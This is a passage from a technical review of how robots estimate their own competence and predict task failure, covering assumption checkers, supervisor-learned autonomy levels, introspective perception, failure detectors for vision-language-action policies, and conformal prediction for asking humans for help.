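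The robot needs records of what happened when its camera was noisy before, but it doesn't need a model of how the noise affects it, which the FaMSeC scores would require.

Cao and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, varying camera image quality together with wheel speed or drift. In every maze, runs with more violations took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They also tested a real robot, a Sawyer arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. It made 30 training runs and 30 test runs, with altered camera settings in 20 of each. For both the arm and the charger robot, alignment checkers distinguished successful runs from failures much earlier than progress checkers did, and a bad camera could be detected before it delayed the robot.

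Progress checkers helped when an alignment checker malfunctioned. In one run, a person spent a minute moving each block away as the arm reached for it. The alignment checker that should have detected the moving objects didn't work properly, so a predictor that used only alignment checkers kept forecasting success. A predictor that also used progress checkers was forecasting failure within 30 to 40 seconds, because the arm was making no progress.

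Neither kind worked well when the robot was severely damaged. In one run, Cao and colleagues changed the charger robot's wheels so that it drove in circles. The alignment checkers detected the fault, but every version of the predictor kept predicting success for a long time. The training runs had included only milder drift, so the predictor had no data on how much harm a fault this large does.

### Whether there are too many assumptions to check

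Israelsen and colleagues object that a robot doing complicated work may rely on a very large number of assumptions. Checking them all could take more computing than making the robot's decisions, and designers can't know in advance which ones will matter. A robot may also succeed even when an assumption is violated. For example, the doughnut truck might get through despite a bad model if the gang's vehicle happened to break down.

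AAT addresses the last point well because it learns from past runs how much each pattern of violations slowed the robot. In one of the arm's runs, a slight change in the room lighting set off a few checkers. The training data included similar cases, so the predictor still forecast success, and the arm finished in just under a minute.

Cao and colleagues reply that a robot doesn't need to check every assumption, because one fault often sets off several checkers. For example, a noisy camera can make the wheels seem to malfunction. In the charger task, checking only the sensors gave good discrimination and took relatively little programming. Progress checkers can catch some of what the designers leave out. Designers could also reuse checkers across robots, especially if common robotics software came with a list of its assumptions.

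This reply is only partly convincing. Every combination of faults in the charger experiment involved the camera, which favours sensor checkers, and progress checkers react only once something has started to go wrong. In a simulated maze where new walls appeared during a run, the designers had written no alignment checker for hitting walls. The robot began hitting walls often after step 29, but the predictor that used only alignment checkers didn't respond until step 36. Adding a progress checker that counted collisions lowered the forecast sooner, but only after collisions had occurred.

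Self-assessment also takes considerable work to build. The charger robot's own software took about 1,100 lines of code, and its self-assessment took over 2,700. Language models may reduce this work. *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (2026) combines them with vision-language models to build monitors from records of a robot's runs. *INPROVF* (2025) uses a language model to propose new skills for the robot after a violation, then formally checks whether they are enough to repair the problem. This method still requires someone to identify the assumptions and include them in a formal specification.

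### Estimating whether the prediction is correct

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a *second-level assessment*, which estimates how likely AAT's prediction is to be correct. AAT's probability first becomes a plain forecast: success if it is above 50%, failure otherwise. A random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees, then estimates the chance that this forecast is right. It uses four inputs:

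- the average distance between the current checker results and the most similar ones in AAT's training data, which is large in unfamiliar conditions;
- the probability that AAT gave to its own forecast, so that a 20% chance of success counts as an 80% forecast of failure;
- the time used so far, as a share of the total time that AAT predicts;
- the share of the task already done, measured by distance travelled or blocks moved.

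(The paper sometimes describes the third input as a ratio to the performance standard, but its formula divides by the predicted total.) The random forest needs its own training data, so Cao and colleagues also tested AAT with the same extra data.

| Task and method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Charger, AAT | 0.916 | 9.2% |
| Charger, AAT with extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% |
| Charger, second-level assessment | 0.939 | 0.7% |
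| Arm, AAT | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Arm, AAT with extra data | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Arm, second-level assessment | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The improvement in calibration is large, but simpler methods can match it. In the charger task, two standard ways of fitting a curve to AAT's probabilities reduced its ECE from 9.2% to 0.7% and 1.3%.

The AUROC figures are harder to compare, because AAT's figure measures how well it ranks successful runs above failed ones, while the second-level figure measures how well correct forecasts are ranked above incorrect ones. Some of the second-level score may also come from how far the run has got, as with other AUROC figures that mix different stages of a run. The share of the task done is one of the inputs, although no single input scored above 0.686 in the charger task. A fairer comparison would turn both outputs into a probability of success, so 90% confidence in a forecast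 of failure would become a 10% chance of success. Cao and colleagues leave combining the two assessments to future work.

For the arm, removing AAT's own probability from the inputs reduced the second-level AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.941. The estimate therefore depended mostly on how familiar the conditions were and how far the run had progressed, although one measure of progress uses AAT's predicted total time. This is relevant to whether a second-level estimate is a higher-order representation. The familiarity measure should also help with faults like the badly damaged wheels, but Cao and colleagues give no separate results for faults outside the training range.

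### Learning from approvals and overrides

A robot can also learn its limits from the people who supervise it, without a list of assumptions. In the *competence-aware system* that Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, the robot chooses a level of autonomy along with each action:

- **Level 0:** a person takes control.
- **Level 1:** the robot asks for approval before acting.
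- **Level 2:** the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
- **Level 3:** the robot acts alone.

The robot uses experience to estimate how likely the person is to approve, reject or override each action in each situation. It then plans for the lowest expected cost, including the person's effort. For instance, suppose that asking for approval to cross a road has a cost of 2 and the person always approves. Supervision has a cost of 1, plus 10 if the person overrides the robot. The robot should prefer supervision if the chance of an override is below 10%. To avoid dangerous experiments, it must get permission before trying a level of autonomy that is not yet allowed in that situation.

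Basich and colleagues tested this on a simulated campus delivery robot. The robot could see the colours of doors but didn't know which colours meant it was allowed to open them, and this changed from building to building. Its model also left out the poor visibility at some crosswalks. On its first delivery, the robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions and did 41.7% alone. By delivery 150 on the same route, it had stopped asking. It did 87.5% of its actions alone and handed the rest to a person. Learning this took about 275 responses from the supervisor. When the start and destination changed each time, it took about 375 responses over 450 deliveries. A simulated car that had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle needed fewer than 60 responses to find the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of situations.

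However, what the robot learns also depends on its supervisor. Basich and colleagues define its competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the supervisor responds, so the system is only as competent as the supervisor believes it to be. A capable robot with a nervous supervisor would learn to keep asking for approval. Too much autonomy may be harder to correct. In their example system, approvals and rejections occur only at level 1 and overrides only at level 2, so a robot that has moved to level 3 gets none of this feedback if its performance later declines.

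The robot can also misinterpret good advice from its supervisor. If it can open push doors but not pull doors, and can't tell them apart, the supervisor's consistent answers will look random to it. According to Basich and colleagues, the robot will still settle on the right level of autonomy for what it can distinguish, but that level may be low.

Their proof that the robot reaches the best level assumes that the supervisor responds consistently and eventually settles into a stable pattern. They left experiments with people to future work. Recent studies suggest that supervisors' responses only roughly indicate a robot's competence. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. The same robot would therefore seem less competent under a novice. In *Q-OIL*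 (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, so their interventions did reflect the robot's performance. But the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

One way to deal with this is to model different supervisors separately. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses data from 27 people and separate models for novices and experts to simulate how each group would intervene.

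In *UniIntervene++* (2026), software takes over part of the supervisor's role. A scheduler divides control between a policy that is still learning, a program that follows a task plan, and a correction that steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration. On a ring-transfer task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. This is consistent with a scheduler that tracks competence, but a scheduler that simply gave the policy more control as training went on would produce a similar pattern.

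### Predicting when the robot will misread what it sees

Learning from failed tasks is difficult because each example takes somebody's time or damages a robot. Vision errors are much more common, and a robot with spare sensors can find many of them by itself. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained a separate model to predict from raw sensor data when a vision system would fail. They found this more effective than using the uncertainty of the vision system's own classifier.

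*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to choosing routes. A wheeled robot estimated distances using a pair of ordinary cameras, a method that can fail on reflective or featureless surfaces. During training, the robot also carried a depth camera, whose readings the researchers treated as correct. They labelled the errors automatically by comparing the two sets of distances, then trained a network to predict the errors from small patches of the image.

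Two more networks then used only the suspicious patches to predict whether the robot was about to fail at its task. They learned from logs of runs in which a person had stepped in. One network processed the patches together and the other separately, and the system accepted a warning only if both networks supported it.

The robot's map consists of places joined by paths, and each path has an estimated probability of failure. Every new prediction changes the estimate by the rule

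new log-odds = log-odds of the prediction + old log-odds − starting log-odds,

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Suppose that a path starts at 1% and the networks predict a 30% chance of failure. The estimate becomes 30%. If they predict 30% again, it jumps to about 95%, because the rule treats the second prediction as independent evidence, and 30% is far above the starting value. Two views of the same shiny wall aren't really independent, so the robot can become too sure that a path is bad. The planner weighs the expected cost of failure against travel time, and may send the robot the long way round.

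Rabiee and colleagues compared their system with a planner that counted past failures on each path. The table shows the share of tasks that each completed.

| Setting | Tasks | Predicting vision errors | Counting past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, small maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated car | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The planner that counts failures has to fail on a path before it can learn to avoid it, so it is at a disadvantage in a new building. On the real robot, the differences were only three and four tasks, so the simulation is stronger evidence. In a simulated environment new to the system, it correctly predicted more than 70% of failures, both those that ended the task and those that a person could fix. Its errors mostly occurred when the cause of a failure looked very different from anything in the training data.

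Rabiee and colleagues also used the same simulation data to train a single network to predict failures directly from whole images. It did about as well in the familiar environment but much worse in the new one. This supports their decision to train on vision errors first, since the recorded task failures were too few for a network to learn which parts of an image mattered.

*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) extends the method to perception software that is one large trained network. It finds errors by checking whether readings from different sensors agree and stay consistent over time, so the robot can keep learning in the place where it works. On data from a real robot, this reduced failures in state estimation, which includes working out where the robot is.

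These systems can predict only failures that begin with perception. A truck that perceives the road perfectly but mispredicts what the gang will do would get no warning. The systems also need an intermediate result, such as a distance, that the robot can compare with another measurement. A large learned policy that turns images directly into movements may not produce one, so failure detectors for these policies often look for warning signs inside the network.

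## Predicting failure from inside a learned robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a network that processes text and images, then train it on recorded demonstrations of robots doing tasks.

OpenVLA, an open-source model that appears in many of these studies, describes each movement with seven numbers for the change in the hand's position and angle and whether the gripper is open. The network spreads probability over a set of bins for each number, as a language model does over possible next words, and the robot executes the most probable bin. Other VLAs, including π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, use flow matching. They start from random noise and refine it into a smooth plan for the next several steps, so they don't produce bin probabilities.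 The robot carries out part of the plan and then generates a new one.

### Why imitation doesn't teach a robot whether it will succeed

Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the movements that demonstrators made, without using any information about how the robot's own attempts turn out. A high probability therefore means that a demonstrator would probably have moved this way, but it doesn't mean the attempt will probably succeed.

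A policy can be uncertain about its actions and still succeed, or be confident and still fail. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) give an example of the first case in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*. While an arm moves with an empty hand, it makes no difference whether the gripper is open or closed. If demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a policy that imitates them perfectly will be uncertain about the gripper even on an attempt that is sure to succeed.

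High confidence on a failing attempt is more dangerous. After missing a mug, an arm may still move its empty gripper to the plate, and the policy may assign high probability to every movement because the demonstrators always moved to the plate at this point. Zollo and Zemel saw signs of this in simulation, where the gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts was widest about halfway through and closed again near the end, when a failed attempt may already be impossible to recover.

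### Success probability depends on the policy

The number a supervisor needs is

V(s) = P(success | the robot is in state s and follows policy π),

where π stands for any policy and has nothing to do with the model names. This is the value function from the doughnut truck's planning problem, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no discounting.

V depends on the policy as well as the scene, so a software update can change it even if the robot and the scene stay the same. Suppose a mug is lying on its side. A policy whose demonstrations included fallen mugs might pick it up 90% of the time, while a policy that saw only upright mugs might manage 20%. Both cases look the same in a photograph of the table, so an estimator also needs information about the policy, either from signals inside it or from a record of its earlier attempts.

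Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that a predictor with the best possible Brier score at every moment must output this value. The argument for a single moment is short. If the true chance of success is p and the predictor states f, the average squared error is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on f, so the best choice is f = p. A real robot can't observe the full state, so in practice p is the chance of success given the images and movements so far.

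### What the estimates are based on

VLAs generally can't answer questions about their confidence in words, as robots run by language models can. Researchers have tried four other approaches:

- **Action-token probabilities** are the probabilities of the bins that the policy chose.
- **Disagreement among repeated samples** is how much the plans differ when the policy generates several for the same moment, or how much a new plan departs from the last one.
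- **Internal activations** are the numbers inside the network before it produces a movement.
- **Learned value functions** are separate networks trained to predict V. They can take activations or action probabilities as input, so they differ from the other approaches in what they learn to predict.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three approaches. It used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks for a simulated arm, and kept three of them out of the detectors' training. The table shows the AUROC on those unseen tasks for the best version of each approach. π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that does use tokens.

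| Signal | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Action-token probabilities | 53.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreement among samples or successive plans | 65.4% | 85.3% |
| Distance to stored activations | 69.5% | 84.6% |
| SAFE (small network trained on activations) | 73.5% | 84.5% |

Activations predicted failure well on both policies. But results differed as much between the two policies as between most pairs of signals, and on π0-FAST the trained network had no advantage.

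### Action-token probabilities

Zollo and Zemel measure confidence as the average probability of the tokens chosen for the first movement. They tested this measure on four VLAs in LIBERO, with 500 attempts for each set of tasks. Across 22 combinations of model and task set, Brier scores were better where the policy succeeded more often. ECE followed the same pattern for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but less clearly for the other two models, whose tokens don't correspond directly to movements.

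The paper also tests two ways to improve calibration. One is a *prompt ensemble*, in which a language model writes 20 rewordings of the instruction. The robot acts on the original wording, but its confidence is the average over the rewordings. This reduced ECE by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. The reductions were smaller for the other models, except MolmoAct, whose ECE rose slightly.

The other method adapts *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps raw confidence to observed success. In OpenVLA, each of the seven numbers that describe a movement has its own probability, and the calibration error of these probabilities differed by up to a factor of two. Zollo and Zemel therefore fitted a separate curve for each number and averaged the results. In some cases, this reduced ECE by almost 20%.

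*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the prompt ensemble on a newer version of OpenVLA. Halfway through the attempts, the ensemble's ECE was only 2.8 points, but its Brier score was 0.165. The policy succeeded about 78% of the time, so always predicting 78% would have given a Brier score of about 0.17. According to Huang and colleagues, the ensemble's confidence stayed close to the average success rate and barely separated successes from failures.

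### Disagreement among samples

Flow-matching policies have no token probabilities, so the natural alternative is to measure disagreement among sampled plans. However, Gu and colleagues found that generating ten plans instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

It also misses failures in which the policy makes the same mistake consistently. An arm that keeps pushing a drawer it should pull may produce ten nearly identical plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore combines two detectors. One detects erratic behaviour by measuring how the policy's plans change over time. The other uses a vision-language model to check the camera images for lack of progress. Together they detect failures as they happen, but they aren't designed to predict them.

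### Internal activations

SAFE trains a small network to predict failure from the activations in the policy's last layer. Each training attempt needs only a success or failure label, not a record of when it went wrong. The method works across tasks because activations from failed attempts at different tasks tend to gather in the same region, which Gu and colleagues call the "failure zone". In their example, an attempt enters this region when the robot drops a pot. A camera would also have shown the pot falling, so the example doesn't establish that the activations contain anything an observer couldn't see.

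Attempt length is another possible shortcut. LIBERO stops an attempt when it succeeds but runs failures until the time limit, so a score that keeps rising could separate successes from failures by length alone. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prevented this by scoring every attempt at a task only up to the length of the shortest attempt at that task. With this control, SAFE's AUROC for OpenVLA on unseen tasks was still 69.5%.

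#### Resemblance and probability of success

A robot's attempt can succeed even if it looks unlike any successful demonstration. VLAConf, which Huang and colleagues posted in May 2026, therefore first computes how closely an attempt resembles successful demonstrations, then converts the result into a probability of success.

The resemblance step assigns a random string of +1s and −1s to each moment of the successful demonstrations, and trains a small network to predict these strings from the policy's activations. Since the strings are random, the network can do no better than output the average string for a group of similar moments. In an average over n moments, the +1s and −1s partly cancel, and the average squared size of each entry is 1/n. A large output therefore means that the situation was rare or absent in the demonstrations. The network also receives the step number, because an open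 gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift.

The conversion step uses Platt scaling on attempts with known outcomes, including failures. The table shows results for π0.5, averaged over three sets of LIBERO tasks.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always state the average success rate | 1.7% | 0.094 | 50.0% |
| Linear predictor trained on outcomes | 5.6% | 0.072 | 73.1% |
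| Another resemblance method (DeepSVDD) | 5.7% | 0.096 | 57.1% |
| VLAConf | 6.2% | 0.068 | 87.6% |

VLAConf has the worst ECE of the four and by far the best AUROC. However, Platt scaling never changes the order of the attempts, so it can't separate harmless novelty from harmful novelty. A new tablecloth and a badly tilted mug get the same probability if they are equally unlike the demonstrations.

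Huang and colleagues also tested whether the confidence was useful for deciding when to ask for help. π0.5 alone succeeded in 88.7% of 300 simulated attempts. When an expert policy briefly took over in the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence, success rose to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when a similar share of attempts, chosen at random, got help. With help in 30% of attempts, success was lower, at 92.0%. The researchers chose which attempts to help using confidence from complete earlier runs, which a robot wouldn't have in advance.

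The real-robot results are weaker. In 151 attempts, a Franka arm put a cup on a table 48 times out of 50 (Brier score 0.053), put a toy duck in a cooker 43 times out of 53 (0.155) and folded a towel 24 times out of 48 (0.271). Always predicting the task's overall success rate would have scored slightly better on all three, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Those rates were known only after the attempts, but the comparison suggests that VLAConf's confidence on the real arm mostly reflected which task was hard.

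#### Warning before the failure

A supervisor can do little with an alarm that comes after the robot has failed. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a detector only on the part of each failed attempt before things went wrong. They used Gemini, Google's AI model, to mark the moment in each video when the mistake became apparent.

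They scored detectors by the share of failures caught before that moment, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flags successes and failures equally often gets 20% on this scale, and a perfect one gets 100%. In simulated tests that held out an entire skill, such as pushing buttons, the new detector scored 39.0% with the policy GR00T, against 30.1% for a version of SAFE. When only individual tasks were new, the two scored about the same. On a real Kinova arm, with 399 attempts at eight tasks, the new detector scored 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unseen ones. SAFE scored 25.1% on the unseen tasks, so both detectors were only slightly better there than the 20% of an uninformative one.

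The method also sets an alarm threshold that limits both false alarms and missed failures, but sets none if the data can't support the requested limits. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of the cases where the method set a threshold, depending on the limit. For methods that control only false alarms, it held in at most 21% of cases. Some of this advantage may come from excluding the 4 to 7 of 14 cases where the method set no threshold.

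### Learning the value function step by step

SAFE's training gives every moment of a failed attempt the same label, even moments when the robot was doing well. *Temporal-difference learning*, a standard method for estimating value functions, instead trains each prediction to match the next one, and only the last prediction to match the actual outcome.

Suppose a robot picks up a mug by its rim in only one training attempt. The arm reaches its usual carrying position, then drops the mug. Of the 20 attempts that pass through that position, 18 succeed. Training directly on outcomes would give the rim grasp a 0% chance of success, because the only attempt that used it failed. Temporal-difference learning would give it about 90%, because the grasp led to a position from which the robot usually succeeds. The higher estimate is better if the drop was bad luck, and worse if the rim grasp weakened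 the robot's hold in a way that the later images didn't show.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied this method both to activations and to sequences of action probabilities. The table shows Brier scores on unseen tasks. The WidowX and Franka results come from real robot arms, and the rest come from the LIBERO simulation benchmark.

| Policy and setting | Average action probability | Activations, trained on outcomes (SAFE) | Activations, step by step | Action probabilities, step by step |
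|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.364 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.197 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.532 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.218 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.141 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.282 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.192 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.294 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.228 |

In the last column, a network that learned from how action probabilities changed over an attempt predicted success about as well as one with access to activations. This is the most surprising result, because simple averages of those probabilities had seemed almost useless for predicting success. It helps users of commercial models, who may be able to see the action probabilities but not the activations.

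Ranking didn't always improve along with the Brier score. In LIBERO, step-by-step training raised the AUROC of the activation-based predictor on unseen tasks from 65.0% to 82.9% for π0 but lowered it from 69.0% to 65.1% for OpenVLA.

A value function can also help the robot choose its actions. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled several movements, simulated one step of each and picked the one with the highest predicted value. This raised OpenVLA's success rate in LIBERO by 15%. The method relied on an accurate simulator, which a robot in a kitchen would have to replace with a learned model.

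### Retraining the policy itself

All the methods so far leave the policy unchanged. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, a November study, retrained OpenVLA so that its own action probabilities would be higher on attempts that were going to succeed. Training used pairs of moments from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. The loss for each pair was

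[max(0, 0.2 − c₊ + c₋)]²,

where c₊ and c₋ are the average probabilities of the chosen bins in the successful and the failed attempt. It is zero once the successful attempt's confidence is at least 0.2 higher.

After retraining, the AUROC of the policy's confidence on 100 test attempts in LIBERO-10 rose from 45% to 73%, with the probabilities summarised in the same way. A simple linear detector on the original policy's activations reached 64%, and the test was too small to show that retraining was better. Task success fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three retrained versions. That drop could be chance, but retraining may have caused it, because the robot uses these same probabilities to choose its movements. A separate detector doesn't carry that risk. Godwin tested only one policy in one simulator, and didn't test whether the new confidence was calibrated.

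### Other policies and outside observers

None of these studies tested a trained detector on a policy other than the one that supplied its training data. Several cover more than one policy, but the researchers fitted a new detector for each. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, notes that detectors based on a policy's activations need this refitting, while those that rely on the camera view can work across policies. The refitting is needed partly because activations have no common format. For example, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) averages OpenVLA's activations over several layers but takes π0's from the last denoising step.

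Detectors may need refitting even after an update to the same robot's software. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) used 434 recorded attempts by a real SO-101 arm to simulate unannounced switches of task or policy version. A detector that kept learning from new outcomes ranked failures better than a fixed one after a switch, but slightly worse when nothing changed.

*OGAM* (2026) comes closest to a detector that works on several policies. It applies one rule, with the same settings, to the attention patterns of four VLAs. These patterns indicate which parts of the image influence the movement. In tests with reworded instructions, the rule detected 87% to 100% of failures and stopped 3% to 5% of successful attempts. Most of the undetected failures were physical, with the policy attending to the right object but the gripper missing it.

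The six studies of calibration and failure prediction also didn't compare their methods with an observer that had only the video. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for SAFE in *ReAP*. They trained one detector on camera images alone, and another that also used the policy's proposed movements to predict what would happen next. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Alarm time is how far through a failed attempt the alarm came, with missed failures counted as 100%.

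| Detector | OpenVLA: accuracy | OpenVLA: alarm time | π0: accuracy | π0: alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, activations | 68.7% | 64% | 86.9% | 38% |
| Camera images only | 74.4% | 45% | 83.8% | 47% |
| Images and proposed movements | 77.0% | 33% | 86.5% | 40% |

The camera-only detector did better than SAFE on OpenVLA and somewhat worse on π0. Access to the policy's activations gave no consistent advantage in LIBERO-10, although Liu and colleagues ran SAFE, the competing method, themselves. The camera-only detector had learned from successful and failed attempts by the policy it was monitoring, which is how an outside observer can take a policy's abilities into account without seeing inside it.

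One explanation is that much of the information in the activations describes the scene. *ActProbe* (2026) argues that they mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, and that this limits how well detectors transfer to new tasks. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) separated a policy's activations into simpler features and linked them to the robot's position, movement and surroundings, much of which a camera could also pick up. Changes in these features helped detect failures in simulation and on a physical robot.

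Outside observers also have weaknesses. Liang and colleagues tested 27 video-based evaluators on 1,117 recordings of real robots. The evaluators' moment-by-moment scores tracked how far the attempt had progressed more closely than whether the task's conditions were met, and no evaluator signalled when the camera had missed the view needed to judge the outcome. *FailBench* (2026) points out that a typical failure benchmark covers only one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure, and instead tests thirteen detectors on 2,197 attempts from fourteen sources.

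### What simulator results show about real robots

Simulators make this research possible because they can restart the same task hundreds of times. Zollo and Zemel estimate that a comparable study on hardware would take thousands of attempts. A simulator is good for comparing methods under identical conditions and measuring how often a policy succeeds in that simulator.

LIBERO can't provide a real robot's success rate, because V also depends on how the world responds to each movement. It leaves out sensor noise, delays, worn parts and breakages, and most of the policies in these studies had extra training on its tasks. A confidence of 90% that is calibrated in LIBERO could therefore be far too high in a real kitchen.

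The detectors may transfer poorly too. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested a version of SAFE that had an AUROC of 85.9% on unseen simulated LIBERO tasks with π0-FAST, but only 56.7% on unseen tasks with a real Franka arm. Step-by-step training raised the real-arm figure to 68.4%. The two settings also differed in their tasks and in how the policy was trained, so the change from simulation to a real arm isn't the only possible cause of the gap.

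Even real attempts can give a misleading picture of calibration. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of the 13 tasks on the Franka arm, which makes ranking easy to measure but fixes the success rate at 50%. When the evidence favours neither outcome, a predictor calibrated on these attempts should output a 50% chance of success. On a robot that normally succeeds nine times out of ten, the correct figure for the same evidence would be 90%, so an engineer would have to recalibrate the predictor on attempts not selected by outcome.

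## Robots run by language models: what they report about their own performance

A vision-language-action model generally can't answer questions about how its task is going, but some robots are run by a general multimodal model, a network that takes in text and images and replies in text. Given an instruction such as "make the kitchen safe", the model uses camera images to choose a next step, such as "turn off the tap", and separate software then moves the robot. Because the model works in language, an engineer can ask it what it has achieved so far, whether it will succeed and how sure it is.

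The planner and the movement software can fail separately. For example, the gripper may drop the cup even when the planner has chosen the right step. The planner can detect the drop only if it appears in the next image or in a message from the software.

### Asking for help when several options survive

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to a list of possible next steps, rather than asking the planner for a report.

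1. The model writes four possible next steps. The software labels them A to D and adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model has to pick a letter, and the software records the probability of each one.
3. The software drops every option below a threshold, which it has set using example scenarios with known correct answers.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it shows them to a person and asks which is right.

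The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the correct one. Suppose the correct option should survive at least 80% of the time, and there are nine example scenarios. In these, the model gave the correct option probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. With N examples and an allowed failure rate ε, the threshold is the value at rank

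⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

counting from the highest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 30%.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl a 50% probability and the metal one 35%, both options remain and the robot asks which to use. If the probabilities are 75% and 15%, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

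The guarantee holds because the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine examples. When all ten are ranked by the probability the model gave the correct option, the new scenario is equally likely to take any place, so it will be in the top eight 80% of the time. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. A worse model gets a lower threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E, but it still met the target by asking for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

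Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen tasks on a real robot with PaLM 2 and a target of 85%. The robot chose an acceptable step 87% of the time with a person's help and 62% without. Even with help, it completed the task only 76% of the time, because the guarantee covers the choice of step and not the movement. The guarantee also depends on the robot describing the scene correctly and being able to carry out whatever step it chooses, and on the person answering faithfully.

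A robot can also meet the target by asking for help in nearly every trial. In a multi-step task, a real arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. It succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75%, but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

Later work tried to improve the questions. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, point out that the rate of asking does not distinguish between three errors. A robot can ask when the instruction was clear, act confidently on the wrong option, or ask the wrong question, such as whether a person who wanted a soda would like Coke, Sprite or an apple. Their planner reads explanations from similar earlier tasks before it chooses. *LBAP* (2024) adds an estimate of whether each step is feasible, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner for use with conformal prediction. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026)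 applies the same calculation to a vision-language model that checks the actions a robot policy proposes.

All of these methods need examples that resemble the robot's future tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this resemblance is less plausible when a robot takes many steps, since each action changes what it meets next. Ren and colleagues partly deal with this by calibrating on whole sequences, scoring each one by the lowest probability that a correct option received at any step. That doesn't help if the robot moves to a home with very different objects and instructions.

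KnowNo's probability is mainly about which step the person wants. A robot could be certain that someone wants the plastic bowl but have no estimate of whether it can lift the bowl.

### Asking for confidence in words

*Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) asked agents in the video game Minecraft to state their confidence in what they saw and in what they planned to do. With a plain request, GPT-4V had an ECE of 27% and an AUROC of 69%. When the prompt told it to make a plan first, these improved to 15% and 82%. The prompts may also have changed how well the agent played, and the models are now old, but the result suggests that stated confidence depends a lot on the prompt.

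*EmbodiedMonitor*, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2026, is a much more detailed test. Eight recent models each attempted the same 100 household tasks in a simulator. Some tasks were single actions, while others had several parts, such as cleaning up a stain with a mop and then sitting down. In each round, the model received:

- one image from the robot's point of view, with numbers on the objects;
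- a text record of the robot's position, posture, hunger and thirst, what it was holding, and the objects in view;
- a log of its earlier actions, its reasons for them and its earlier self-assessments.

The model then made judgments of four kinds, which Yang and colleagues checked against the simulator's own records:

- **Current progress:** which of the task's requirements does the robot meet now?
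- **Change:** did the last step make progress, change nothing, or undo something?
- **Forecast:** which requirements will the robot have met by the end? The models answered this before starting and again in each round.
- **Looking back:** which requirements did the robot meet in the end?

A model could do well on easy tasks by assuming that every action worked, so the simulator sometimes interfered. It made the robot drop an object, stopped it short of its destination, or turned the lights back on, without sending an error message. It interfered 0.9 times per attempt on average, and not at all in about half of the attempts.

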